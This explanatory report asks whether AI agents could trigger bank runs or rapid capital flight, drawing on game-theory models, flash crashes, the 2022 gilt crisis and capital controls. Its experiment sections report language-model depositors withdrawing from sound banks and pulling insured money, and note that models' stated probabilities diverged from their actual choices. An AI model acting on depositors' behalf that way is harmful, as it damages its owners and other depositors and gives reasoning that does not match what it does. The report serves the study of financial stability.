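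Even with that permission, money leaves a bank more slowly than depositors can order it moved, as the queue at Silicon Valley Bank showed. Its depositors would have needed at least 14,200 instant payments of up to $10 million each to withdraw the $142 billion they asked for. A payment network could handle that many, but a bank that runs out of cash and credit at the Federal Reserve cannot send another payment. Larger transfers through Fedwire would have to wait for its opening hours.

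So a bank could plausibly receive more withdrawal orders than it can meet within seconds, but it is much less plausible that most of the money would leave that quickly. The bank would be in serious trouble either way, but while orders are still waiting to be paid, the authorities can lend to it or close it before the first depositors have taken everything. Foster worries that the Federal Reserve would have to decide how much to lend using quarterly reports up to three months old.

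### Why agents might leave together

Fast agents cause a run only if they agree that the bank may fail. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann explain why they might agree. They model a crisis as a game in which financial institutions' AI systems choose whether to run or stay. They assume that each institution maximizes profit as long as its risk of ruin stays acceptably small. On almost every day the risk is small, so the institution pursues profit. On the rare day when its own failure looks possible, it puts survival first, and pulling money out of a doubtful bank becomes the sensible choice even if it is expensive.

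The example bank, before any drift, gives an idea of how much this change of goal matters. Suppose a depositor who waits gets 1.08 if there is no run and nothing if there is one, while a depositor who leaves gets 1 if there is no run and has a chance s of getting 1 if there is. Someone who cares only about the average result will leave when the probability of a run is above

0.08 / (0.08 + s).

If she is sure to be near the front of the queue, s is 1 and she leaves at 7.4 per cent. A company that needs the money for wages and will accept no more than a 1 per cent risk of losing it leaves at 1 per cent. The same bad news could make the company leave while the first depositor stays.

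The formula also shows why speed matters in the game. If everyone runs and the bank pays them in random order, s is 0.6, and our depositor stays until the probability of a run reaches 11.8 per cent. With a fast agent that guarantees her a place at the front, she leaves once it reaches 7.4 per cent. If all depositors buy fast agents, nobody's place in the queue improves, but the run happens sooner.

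Danielsson and Uthemann's third ingredient is shared information. AI systems that learn from the same data, or rely on the same few models, are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the bank's 100 depositors has an agent that wrongly concludes, one time in ten, that the bank is failing. If the agents make their mistakes independently, about ten depositors leave, and the chance that 27 or more leave is roughly one in a million. If all the agents share one model and make the same mistake, the chance that everyone leaves is one in ten. Even independent mistakes are dangerous after a drift. At the bank that had already lost 15 deposits, 12 more departures would bring the total to 27, and the chance that at least 12 of the remaining 85 depositors leave by mistake is about one in seven.

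Danielsson and Uthemann conclude from these assumptions that AI could calm markets or destabilise them, depending on the size of the shock. When the systems judge a shock to be mild, they do best by holding their positions or buying what others are selling, which dampens the shock and may make small disturbances rarer. When they judge it to be severe, each does best by leaving first, which makes the crisis worse than it would be among slower and more varied people.

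The argument explains why agents might run together, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours, but they base this on their judgement of the software, not on a result of the game. Their players are financial institutions, not households, and they assume that those institutions let AI systems act or follow their advice almost at once. Barr said that, as far as he knew, nobody yet used generative AI to trade autonomously on a large scale. Agents also don't always agree. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found that the kind of AI made a large difference to how well the players coordinated in simulations.

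### Would agents believe a false rumour?

A false signal can start a run. Danielsson compares AI-made fakes with a London fraud of 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with the false news that Napoleon was dead. The stock market rose until people discovered the hoax. A convincing fake video about a failing bank could now reach the whole world in seconds, and Danielsson expects a run to begin before anyone can tell whether it is real.

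In a February 2025 survey, the research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed about 500 people in the United Kingdom false, AI-generated claims that customers' money was not safe at their bank. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 per cent said they were somewhat likely to. The researchers combined these answers with average account balances and the price of online advertising, and estimated that £10 spent on spreading such claims could move as much as £1 million.

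The survey measured only what people said they would do. Saying you would switch banks is easier than switching, and participants had no chance to see the bank's denial or notice that their friends were unconcerned. British deposit insurance covered £85,000 per person at the time, so most of them probably also had nothing to lose if the bank failed. The £1 million estimate has the same weaknesses. The survey is reasonable evidence that people find such fakes alarming, but weak evidence of how much money would leave a bank.

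An agent might be harder to fool than a person. In a few seconds it could compare a frightening video with the bank's accounts, regulators' announcements and other news reports, which few people would do before moving their money. It could also work out that its owner's balance is insured. These checks would stop some false alarms before they spread, especially those that one official web page could disprove.

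But even an agent that knows a rumour is false has to consider whether other depositors believe it. In the example, if 27 credulous people leave, the other 73 should leave too, however well informed they are. Careful agents protect a bank only if there are enough of them and each expects the rest to stay. An agent told to leave at any rumour would make matters worse for everyone, including depositors with better agents.

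### Who would have a reason to run

Insurance is the main reason to doubt that household agents would cause a classic run. A depositor with less than $250,000 in an American bank gets her money back if the bank fails, usually within a few days. In the example, insurance would guarantee her 1 if she waited through a run and 1.08 if there was none, so withdrawing early could never earn her more than waiting. Payment records from March 2023 suggest that ordinary customers mostly left their deposits where they were.

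Insured customers may have stayed partly because leaving was a nuisance, and agents would remove that nuisance. An insured customer gains almost nothing by running, but she also loses almost nothing if her agent can move the money for free and bring it back next week. A standing order like the one Foster imagines might not distinguish between insured and uninsured money. The protection that insurance gives a bank would then depend on whether designers had built that distinction into their agents' rules.

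For now, few AI agents could take part in a bank run. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical obstacles and depositors' inertia make it hard for Muse or any other agent to sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks soon. BTC-ECHO reports that about 69,000 agents were recently active on x402, a standard that lets AI agents make payments by themselves. The sums involved are small compared with American banks' deposits.

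The companies that emptied Silicon Valley Bank would gain far more than a household from leaving first, because they have large uninsured balances, accounts at several banks and staff whose job is to protect the money. McKinsey expects agents to go further than the cash-management software that smaller firms already use, by managing each firm's money continuously according to its preferences. If a finance director adds the bank's safety to those preferences, the agent will watch for signs of trouble on behalf of the same kind of depositor that ran in 2023. It can act on those signs immediately only if the firm no longer requires a second employee to approve large payments.

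## Do AI systems run on banks in experiments?

No one has yet documented a run on a real bank by AI agents, so the closest evidence comes from simulations in which AI systems act as depositors or investors. In three recent experiments, some of these systems withdrew their money even when the bank or fund was sound. The results differ on when this happens, largely because the researchers used different kinds of AI and gave them different instructions.

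### Investors who learn and investors who reason

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, the working paper behind a European Central Bank (ECB) bulletin of May 2026, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors who each own one share. Thirty of them choose between redeeming, which means cashing in now for 1, and staying. The other 20 always stay. The fund must sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1, so redemptions hurt those who remain. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

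2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming pays more whatever the others do. Above about 0.76, staying pays more even if the other 29 all redeem. In between, the best choice depends on everyone else, as in the Diamond-Dybvig model. At θ = 0.65, for example, an investor who stays gets 1.30 if nobody redeems and 0.85 if the other 29 do.

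One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning that starts with no information about the rules. For each level of θ, a Q-learning program keeps one score for redeeming and another for staying. After each round, it moves the score for its choice a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. It usually makes the choice with the higher score, but sometimes picks at random to learn more. These random picks become less frequent as training goes on. Each program played 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times.

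The other group consisted of language models, which had no practice at the game. The researchers gave the payoff formula to DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and told it to maximise its return. They queried it separately for each investor.

The Q-learning programs and the language models both redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and stayed when it was above the upper limit. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs acted together, switching from all redeeming to all staying at a single value of θ, while some language models redeemed and others stayed. The language models' written reasoning shows that they split because identical queries led them to different predictions about what the other investors would do, and nothing in the prompt favoured one prediction over another. When an investor played alone, both kinds of AI made nearly the right choice at every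 level of θ, so the difference came from having to guess what others would do.

Adding a risk of default made the Q-learning programs prone to runs. In this version, θ is the probability that the fund earns its full return, and investors who stay get nothing if it doesn't. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change her behaviour. The language models' behaviour changed little, but the Q-learning programs all redeemed even when the fund was strong.

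Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner who has been burned avoids the stove and never finds out that it is usually cold. Suppose θ is 0.7 and everyone stays, so that staying pays 2 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, or 1.4 on average. If a program's score for staying is 1.4, four defaults in a row reduce it to 0.92, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of four defaults in any given four rounds is less than 1 per cent, but such a streak is almost sure to occur over thousands of rounds. The program then redeems and tries staying only when it picks at random, which it does less than 1 per cent of the time by the end of training. Each program that redeems also lowers the others' payoff from staying, which lowers their scores for staying.

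This weakness comes partly from the settings. A program that gave less weight to each new result, or kept experimenting for longer, would recover more easily from bad luck. The finding is a reason to worry about software that learns from its own losses, but it doesn't show that every learning system would run on a bank.

In a third version, each investor saw only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ, as in Goldstein and Pauzner's model of bank runs. Theory then predicts a single cut-off at which investors switch between staying and redeeming, about 0.57 for these payoffs. The language models now acted much more alike and switched close to the cut-off. The Q-learning programs redeemed more often than they should have, though not all at once. Private information made the language models easier to predict, but it also made them redeem together when their estimates were unfavorable.

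### Depositors who read each other's posts

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates depositors who, unlike the investors in the ECB experiment, can post messages to each other on a social network. The simulation has three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the bank's figures, the share of depositors who withdrew in the previous round, and posts from the depositor's contacts, then decides whether that depositor withdraws. The simulation runs for 50 rounds, which represent about eight days.

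Rajan and Ruaño calibrated the network with tweets that Cookson and colleagues collected. A small number of accounts produced most of the retweets about Silicon Valley Bank, so the simulation gives a few depositors many contacts. Tweets about First Republic rose soon after tweets about Silicon Valley Bank. The link was only a fifth as strong between tweets about Silicon Valley Bank and tweets about the bank chosen to represent safe regional banks. Rajan and Ruaño describe this calibration as rough.

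In the main simulation, Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30 per cent of its deposits, First Republic failed after losing 40 per cent, and the regional bank lost 6 per cent and survived. The order matches the events of 2023, but the researchers had built much of it into the simulation. They scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline, started the regional bank with the lowest risk of default, and reduced the effect of bad news on it by 80 per cent.

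A more informative test switched the channels of contagion on and off, with 20 runs for each setting.

| Channels switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| News of Silicon Valley Bank's trouble | 1 |
| Social networks within each bank | 1 |
| Links between the two banks' depositors | 4 |
| Links and networks | 13 |
| All three | 17 |

Panic crossed from one bank to the other through links between their depositors, some of whom had accounts at both, and then spread through the networks. Neither the links nor the networks did much damage alone. Rajan and Ruaño also report a sharp tipping point at a news channel strength of about 0.10 on their scale. First Republic survived most simulations below that level and failed in most above it. But with links and networks switched on, it failed in 13 of the 20 simulations in the table that had no news channel.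 The tipping point therefore depends on the other two channels, so a supervisor could not use it as a general warning level.

The researchers also replaced the language models with depositors who followed a simple formula, and found the same tipping point. They conclude that the contagion comes from the structure of the simulation. This makes the result more robust, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about language models in particular.

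More surprisingly, insured depositors in the simulation withdrew at a rate of 34.5 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for uninsured ones. These rates probably include withdrawals that were requested but not paid, since no bank lost more than 40 per cent of its deposits and the simulation processes withdrawals worth at most a tenth of a bank's initial deposits each round. Still, many agents tried to withdraw insured money that was never at risk, which ordinary customers seem not to have done in March 2023.

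### Fifteen depositors and twelve rounds

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (September 2026) tests newer models in an experiment called FRAIL. Its bank has 15 depositors with about one unit each, 1.125 in cash, and long-term assets of 15.075 that fetch 0.85 per unit if sold early. These proportions and the returns closely match those that Rajan and Ruaño calculated for Silicon Valley Bank. A depositor who leaves gets 1, and one who stays for all 12 rounds gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank can pay eight depositors and still meet its promises to the rest. A ninth withdrawal makes it insolvent, and the remaining six then get about 0.82 each. A depositor who cares only about her average payoff should therefore stay unless she thinks the bank is more than about 40 per cent likely to fail.

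Seven models each played the game five times, with copies of the same model playing all 15 depositors. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 games. It failed every time with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and survived every time with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These two outcomes correspond to the two equilibria in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

The agents did even worse at debt rollover, in which eight lenders decide in turn whether to renew a loan or demand repayment. The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 games, usually before its first assets had matured. The agents did better at crowdfunding, in which fifteen backers had to pledge at least 14 units between them, and succeeded in 27 of 35 games. A hesitant backer does little harm because the others can wait for her, and everyone gets a refund if the project never starts. In the other two games, early departures force sales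 at a loss.

No model was consistently cautious or bold across the games. DeepSeek never lost the bank but lost every debt game. Claude Sonnet 5 lost every bank game, won three of its five debt games, and never launched a crowdfunding project. With only five games per model, a model that failed all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43 per cent.

FRAIL's way of recording decisions probably adds to the failures. Each agent reports a percentage chance that it will withdraw this round, and the software draws the outcome at random. If all 15 agents report 5 per cent in every round, at least nine of them leave within 12 rounds about one time in five. At 10 per cent, this happens nine times in ten. An agent that reports 10 per cent has mostly decided to stay, and it cannot allow for this build-up because nobody tells it how many rounds there are. But the average reported chance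 rose towards 53 per cent during the games, so many agents did favour leaving.

The researchers then let agents make promises to stay, which the software enforced. In one arrangement, the bank, borrower or project founder paid for these promises. In a second, it asked for promises without paying, and agents who signed could leave after giving notice. In the third, agents formed a coalition whose members could see how much money the group had committed.

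| Arrangement | Bank survived | Borrower repaid | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Paid promises | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| Unpaid agreements | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Coalitions | 26 | 20 | 30 |

*Successful games out of 35.*

Paying depositors for promises helped the bank least. The payments added to what the bank owed, so it made fewer offers, and depositors committed less money than under the free arrangements. Coalitions worked best for the bank, partly because they locked in almost enough money to prevent a failure. The bank fails once withdrawals exceed 8.48 of the 15 units, so the other depositors cannot bring it down if more than 6.52 units are locked in. Coalition members locked in 6.35 units on average in the first round, in effect creating a voluntary gate on withdrawals. Depositors outside the coalition also became calmer, and the chance of withdrawal that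 they reported stayed near 20 per cent.

The coalition barely helped the two GPT models, which saved the bank in only one of ten games. Better economic conditions also didn't help much when agents could not make promises. With more cash and higher returns, the bank survived just three of 20 games among the four retested models.

### Why the results differ

The results of the ECB experiment and FRAIL conflict less than they appear to, although the language models seem more prone to run in FRAIL. The ECB's models always stayed when the fund was strong enough to survive redemption by all 30 active investors. FRAIL's bank could not survive a full run, so it is fairer to compare it with the fund's middle range, where the ECB's models also split between staying and redeeming. A split reduces the return of the fund's remaining investors, but they decide only once and the fund can always pay. In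 FRAIL, those who stay must decide again each round and those who leave never return, so a similar split can destroy the bank over 12 rounds.

The instructions differed too. The ECB prompt told the model to maximise its return. FRAIL asked it to simulate a depositor, as did Rajan and Ruaño, which invites it to imitate a frightened person. FRAIL's prompt added that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". Rajan and Ruaño's prompt went further by mentioning a possible bank run in its first line and telling the agent that it was "more likely to withdraw" if its contacts were worried or many people had just left. Panic therefore spreads partly because of the prompts.

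The ECB's finding that default risk did not affect how language models behaved probably also depends on the wording of the prompt. An agent told to put protecting the money first, as the institutions in the Danielsson-Uthemann model do, might react much more strongly to that risk.

The ECB experiment is somewhat reassuring about agents that share a model. Anand and colleagues set the model's randomness as low as it would go, and identical copies with identical instructions still made different decisions. Agents may still agree when the evidence clearly favors one choice. None of the three experiments mixed models from different companies in one game, although a real bank's customers would probably use different companies' models.

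### From prompted models to real depositors

Other work confirms that small changes to the instructions or setting can alter what a model does with money. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) ran a simulated stock market and found that language models consistently followed the trading strategies they were given. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) showed models an image unrelated to the payoffs before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Cheerful images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the probabilities the models stated. This matters for the ECB experiment, which relies on written reasoning to explain why investors redeemed. It also suggests that an alarming picture could affect even an agent that correctly judges the bank to be sound.

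Language models have probably also read about bank runs, including the economic models these games are based on. Anand and colleagues argue that their investors were not just repeating the textbook answer. In the middle range, each textbook solution has everyone doing the same thing, but the language models split. The results also held when the researchers removed the financial story from the prompt. This is fair evidence but not conclusive, because the textbook gives two solutions for the middle range, and separate copies might have recalled different ones. When private estimates left only one textbook solution, the language models moved close to it. A better test would change the rules so that the familiar answer was wrong.

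The models' knowledge of the theory is a serious problem if they stand in for people, since few depositors have that knowledge. Rajan and Ruaño compared their model's choices with those of people in a laboratory experiment. Both became more likely to withdraw as the bank became more fragile, but the model's choices varied less. In experiments meant to represent AI agents, knowledge of the theory is part of what researchers want to study, because agents dealing with real banks will have it too.

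Real agents would also face conditions that these games leave out. Neither FRAIL nor the ECB experiment includes deposit insurance, and no agent in any of the three games can ask its owner what to do. We can also learn almost nothing about speed from the games. A round has no fixed length in FRAIL, and Rajan and Ruaño chose to make each round in their simulation last about four hours. FRAIL's 77 per cent failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how often real agents would bring down a bank. The experiments are better for finding conditions that change the outcome, such as private information or early promises to stay.

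Central banks have started a larger experiment. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, to see what makes their decisions more or less alike. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) says the work could also explore whether agents' goals should include public policy aims. In August 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and had published no results. The agents will manage portfolios rather than deposits, so the project should reveal more about sudden sales in markets than about bank runs.

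## Could money leave a whole country at machine speed?

Investment managers like those in Project Logos hold government bonds and foreign currencies, so if they all sold at once, they could hurt a country as well as its banks. Residents can make this worse by moving their savings into dollars or euros. Such capital flight is most like a bank run when the government has promised a fixed exchange rate.

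### How a country differs from a bank

A bank depositor has a claim on one institution. People who move money out of a country may be giving up its government's bonds, deposits in its banks or its cash, and most of them end up selling its currency. Under a fixed exchange rate, or peg, the central bank buys that currency with its foreign reserves, its holdings of dollars and other foreign assets. The peg works like a bank's promise to pay on demand, because people who sell early get the full rate, while those who wait may be left with a devalued currency once the reserves run low.

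If the currency floats, each seller has to find a private buyer, and the price falls until someone is willing to buy. The central bank hasn't promised to defend a fixed rate, but the fall makes imports and foreign debts more expensive. It also gives people some reason to stay, because they would get less foreign currency by selling now.

No outside insurer guarantees all these claims. A central bank can create its own currency to lend to local banks and buy the government's bonds, but it cannot create dollars. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends foreign currency to countries that run short, and other central banks sometimes do too, but they negotiate the amount and the conditions. Cyprus and Greece use the euro, so they depend on the European Central Bank even for their everyday currency.

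Suppose a country has $60 billion in reserves and needs $20 billion of it for essential imports and debts, which leaves $40 billion to defend its peg. If people exchange local currency for $1 billion of these reserves a day, the defence lasts 40 trading days, or eight weeks. If software exchanges $1 billion every 15 minutes around the clock, the defence lasts ten hours. Suppose also that the IMF can lend $30 billion after ten trading days. In the slow case, the country has spent only $10 billion when the loan arrives, and the loan brings its usable reserves back up to $60 billion. In the fast case, the $40 billion runs out on the first day, before the loan can arrive.

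Speed alone does not break the peg, because people need local currency to exchange for foreign currency. If those who want to leave have only $30 billion worth and cannot borrow more, the defence succeeds at either speed, with $10 billion to spare. Central banks therefore raise interest rates to make borrowing expensive. But an annual rate of 20 per cent costs a speculator only about 0.05 per cent a day, which is trivial if she expects the currency to fall by a fifth tomorrow. This is why Sweden's central bank raised its overnight rate to 500 per cent in September 1992, though it still gave up its peg two months later.

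### When speculators attack a peg

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) gives the standard account of when an attack on a currency peg succeeds. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures the strength of the economy. Each speculator can pay t to borrow and sell one unit of the currency, hoping to buy it back for less. If the government abandons the peg e\*, the currency falls to f(θ), which is higher in a stronger economy, and the speculator makes e\* − f(θ) − t. If the government keeps the peg, the speculator loses t. The government abandons the peg once defending it costs more than the peg is worth to the government, and that cost rises with the share of speculators who attack.

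When θ is very low, the government abandons the peg even if nobody attacks. When θ is very high, the currency would fall by less than t, so attacking never pays. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack", and an attack works only if enough people join it. If everyone knows θ exactly, the peg can either hold or collapse in this middle range, as a bank can either survive or fail in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

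Morris and Shin then give each speculator a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ, no more than ε away from the truth. As in Goldstein and Pauzner's model of bank runs, this leaves a single critical value, and the government abandons the peg if and only if θ is at or below it. To find that value, consider a speculator whose estimate leaves her exactly undecided. She does not know how her estimate ranks among the others, so the share of speculators with gloomier estimates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes a share a of them to break the peg, she puts the chance of success at 1 − a. When the estimates are almost exact, the attack therefore succeeds if

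(1 − a) × (e\* − f(θ)) ≥ t.

Morris and Shin's published formula uses a chance of one half where it should use 1 − a. The economist Frank Heinemann corrected the error in the same journal in 2000.

Suppose the currency would fall by 20 per cent and an attack costs 5 per cent. If 60 per cent of speculators must attack to break the peg, the undecided speculator sees a 40 per cent chance of success and an expected gain of 8 per cent, which exceeds the cost, so the peg falls. If 80 per cent must attack, her expected gain is only 4 per cent and the peg survives. If cheaper trading then cuts the cost to 3 per cent, that peg falls too. Morris and Shin find that higher transaction costs prevent some attacks, though a small tax on trading has the most effect when an attack would do little damage.

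If speculators had twice as much money, 40 per cent of them could break the stronger peg instead of 80 per cent, and the expected gain would rise from 4 to 12 per cent. Morris and Shin concluded that when speculators are well informed, extra money hardly matters and capital controls would do little good, but that conclusion depends on the uncorrected formula.

More precise private information makes attacks slightly less likely in this model. A speculator with a rough estimate has to allow for the economy being much weaker than it looks, which would make the currency fall further and increase her gain. If the currency would fall by an average of 26 per cent when an attack works, her expected gain at the stronger peg is 5.2 per cent, so she attacks even at a cost of 5 per cent. Heinemann and Gerhard Illing show in *Speculative attacks* that the model also has a single critical value for a broader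 class of probability distributions.

Morris and Shin put more weight on what speculators know about each other. Suppose the government would abandon the peg even without an attack if θ were below 0.20, and that estimates are off by at most 0.01. A speculator whose estimate is above 0.21 knows that θ is above 0.20. She needs an estimate above 0.23 to be sure that everyone else knows it too, and one above 0.25 to be sure that everyone knows that everyone knows. However accurate her estimate, at some level she can no longer be sure. A rumour can therefore start an attack even if nobody believes it contains information about the economy. Morris and Shin suggest that this explains how political unrest affected Mexico's currency in 1994. They recommend prominent public announcements, and think President Clinton's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico worked more because it was public than because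 of its size.

But if every speculator sees the same exact figure and it falls in the middle range, both outcomes become possible again. AI systems that read the same news feed in the same second, and interpret it the same way, would come closer to that case than people who hear different versions over several days. An official statement could then calm them all or prompt them all to sell. The model cannot show how fast that would happen, because its speculators choose only once.

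### Three sudden moves

Automated trading has already moved currencies and government bonds very quickly. Officials investigated the three best-known cases in detail.

| Market and date | Largest move | Time taken | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ten-year Treasury bond, 15 October 2014 | Yield fell 0.16 percentage points | About 6 minutes | About four-fifths within the next 5 minutes |
| Sterling against the dollar, 7 October 2016 | Sterling fell about 9% | About 40 seconds | To 2.2% below the starting price within 13 minutes |
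| Yen against the dollar, 3 January 2019 | Yen rose 3% | About 30 seconds | About half within a few minutes |

The 2014 move was a rush into American government debt, since a bond's yield falls when its price rises. That morning's retail sales figures were slightly weak, but such figures would normally have lowered the yield by only about 0.02 percentage points. The sharpest movement came an hour later, with no news. The joint staff report by the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other American agencies identifies no single cause. High-speed trading firms accounted for more than half of all trading that day, and for almost three-quarters of trading in the ten-year bond while its price was rising sharply. They and the banks had reduced the amounts they offered to trade, so the orders waiting were only about 20 per cent of their usual size.

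Some of these firms' programs bought aggressively and added to positions they already held. Others kept selling to the buyers, which probably explains why the price moved in small steps instead of jumping. Although the price moved a long way, the firms as a group ended the 12 minutes with almost the same holdings as before.

Sterling's fall began just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) gives a timeline to the second. Sterling dropped from $1.26 to about $1.25 in eight seconds, as people sold £252 million on one of the main trading platforms. Four seconds later, the futures exchange in Chicago paused trading for ten seconds because prices had moved so quickly. Dealers in the main currency market widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and sterling reached a low of $1.149. The news story that many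 commentators blamed, about the French president's demands over Brexit, appeared online ten seconds after the fall had started.

The BIS inquiry gives more weight to orders that customers and banks had set up in advance. Some customers had left stop-loss orders. Banks that had sold currency options needed to sell more sterling as it fell to balance their exposure, and some did this automatically whatever the price. Data from 12 large banks suggest that these two kinds of order could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales, compared with just over £2 billion actually traded on the two platforms that BIS studied. Traders in Asia with little experience of sterling and low risk limits may have added to the disorder. Investment banks and other dealers amplified the fall by leaving the market, according to *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, from the FCA, the British regulator.

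The yen's rise in 2019 also came at a quiet hour, after the American markets had closed and during a Japanese public holiday. Apple had just cut its sales forecast, partly because of China's slowdown, and investors were becoming nervous. Many Japanese savers had borrowed yen to hold currencies that paid more interest, and their brokers' stop-loss orders sold those currencies as losses grew. The Reserve Bank of Australia considers these sales a likely cause (*The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event*, 2019). It also suspects that trading programs contributed, some by switching themselves off in unusual conditions and others by betting that a price would keep moving. The Australian dollar fell by 3 per cent against the American dollar within two minutes.

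These cases show that software can move the price of a major currency faster than any official could react. They are weaker evidence about capital flight, because most of the selling came from rules tied to price levels, and few people still wanted to sell once those rules had executed. Sterling stopped falling at about the price where the preset orders would have run out. The currency of a country with doubtful finances might not recover in the same way. The BIS raises that possibility as a risk to financial stability, but notes that previous flash events were mostly short and harmless. Automated dealers also withdrew for much the same reasons a person would, and sudden price gaps occurred in older markets where people traded by voice.

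### Britain's bond crisis took days

The British crisis of 2022 was slower but did more damage. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy long-term British government bonds, known as gilts. These bonds rise and fall in value along with the pensions a scheme has promised. On Friday 23 September the government announced a large budget giveaway, and gilt prices fell.

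Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the following days in a letter to Parliament. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by about 0.5 percentage points on Monday. It fell by 0.2 points on Tuesday morning, then rose by 0.67 points before the evening. Before that week, the largest daily rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points. Fund managers warned that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. On Wednesday the Bank offered to buy gilts, and the yield fell by more than a point that day.

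The funds sold because their lenders required more collateral as gilt prices fell. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) illustrate the problem in *What caused the LDI crisis?* with a pension scheme that has £100. It puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilts fall by 20 per cent, the fund has £120 of gilts and £120 of debt, so its capital is gone. The pension scheme still has £70 elsewhere and could rescue the fund, but its trustees may have to approve the transfer, and the fund may have to sell before they do.

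Pinter and colleagues estimate that these sales reduced prices by about 7 per cent, roughly half the total fall. They compared gilts that LDI funds held heavily with similar gilts that the funds did not. They call the estimate a lower bound because the sales could also have raised yields across the whole market. The share of gilts sold was about 11 percentage points higher among funds that pooled money from many pension schemes than among funds with a single investor, which fits the idea that it takes longer to collect cash from many owners.

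Bank of England staff disagree about what this implies. A Bank speech that Markets Media reprinted gave the root cause as "poorly managed leverage", meaning that the funds had borrowed too much to cope with losses. Pinter and colleagues argue that the debt was small compared with the pension schemes' total assets, and that slow transfers between the schemes and the funds did more harm. The two explanations are compatible, since debt created the need for urgent transfers and the funds had to sell when those transfers came late. But the second explanation complicates the case for human approval as a safeguard, because approval steps delayed the money that could have stopped the sales while the lenders' demands kept arriving on time.

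### Capital controls as a country's halt

A government that cannot meet the demand for foreign money can impose capital controls, which stop people from taking money out of the country. These controls are similar to a trading halt, but they tend to last for years instead of minutes. They may also limit cash withdrawals from banks, particularly in a country that shares its currency with others, because euros withdrawn in Athens can be spent in Berlin.

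| Country | What the government blocked | How long it lasted | Ways around it | Later borrowing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Foreign investors could not take out money from selling securities for a year, and trading of the currency outside the country ended | From September 1998. An exit tax replaced the ban in February 1999 and ended in 2001 | Few signs of large leaks, though trade and direct investment were exempt | $1bn for ten years in May 1999, at 3.3 points above American government debt |
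| Iceland | Most transfers of capital abroad | From late 2008 to March 2017 | Trading of Icelandic króna outside the country, at a lower price | $1bn for five years in June 2011, at about 5% |
| Cyprus | Cash withdrawals above €300 a day, and large transfers abroad | From March 2013 to April 2015 | Some foreign units of Cypriot banks, including in London, stayed open while the banks at home were shut | €750m for five years in June 2014, at 4.85% |
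| Greece | Cash withdrawals above €60 a day, and most transfers abroad without approval | From June 2015 to September 2019 | Households and firms had withdrawn about a quarter of deposits over the preceding months | €3bn for five years in July 2017, at 4.625% |

Malaysia provides the best evidence that capital controls can help. Its economy recovered quickly after it imposed them in September 1998, but so did those of South Korea and Thailand, which had taken IMF loans and imposed no comparable controls. Many economists concluded that the controls had made little difference. Rodrik and Kaplan, in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?*, object that by the summer of 1998 the worst was over in South Korea and Thailand, while Malaysia's crisis was still deepening. They therefore compare each country's recovery from the start of its own policy rather than over the same dates. On this comparison,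 output recovered faster, jobs and wages fell less, and the stock market turned round sooner in Malaysia than under the IMF programmes.

The result depends on the assumption that Malaysia was about to get worse, which nobody can observe directly. Its neighbours' recovery may also have helped Malaysia by the time it acted, while South Korea had no such help a year earlier. Still, Malaysia avoided the disaster critics had predicted, and money did not pour out when the one-year ban would have expired in September 1999.

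Iceland's experience was less encouraging about how long controls last. After its three largest banks collapsed, politicians talked of lifting the controls within three months. Scrutton and Robertsson (2013) report in *Iceland Offers Hard Lessons for Cyprus on Capital Controls* that the head of the country's employers' confederation feared the controls would become permanent. They also report that Iceland had just extended them indefinitely when Cyprus's finance minister said his country's would probably last "a matter of weeks". Iceland's lasted more than eight years, and the last of Cyprus's lasted about two.

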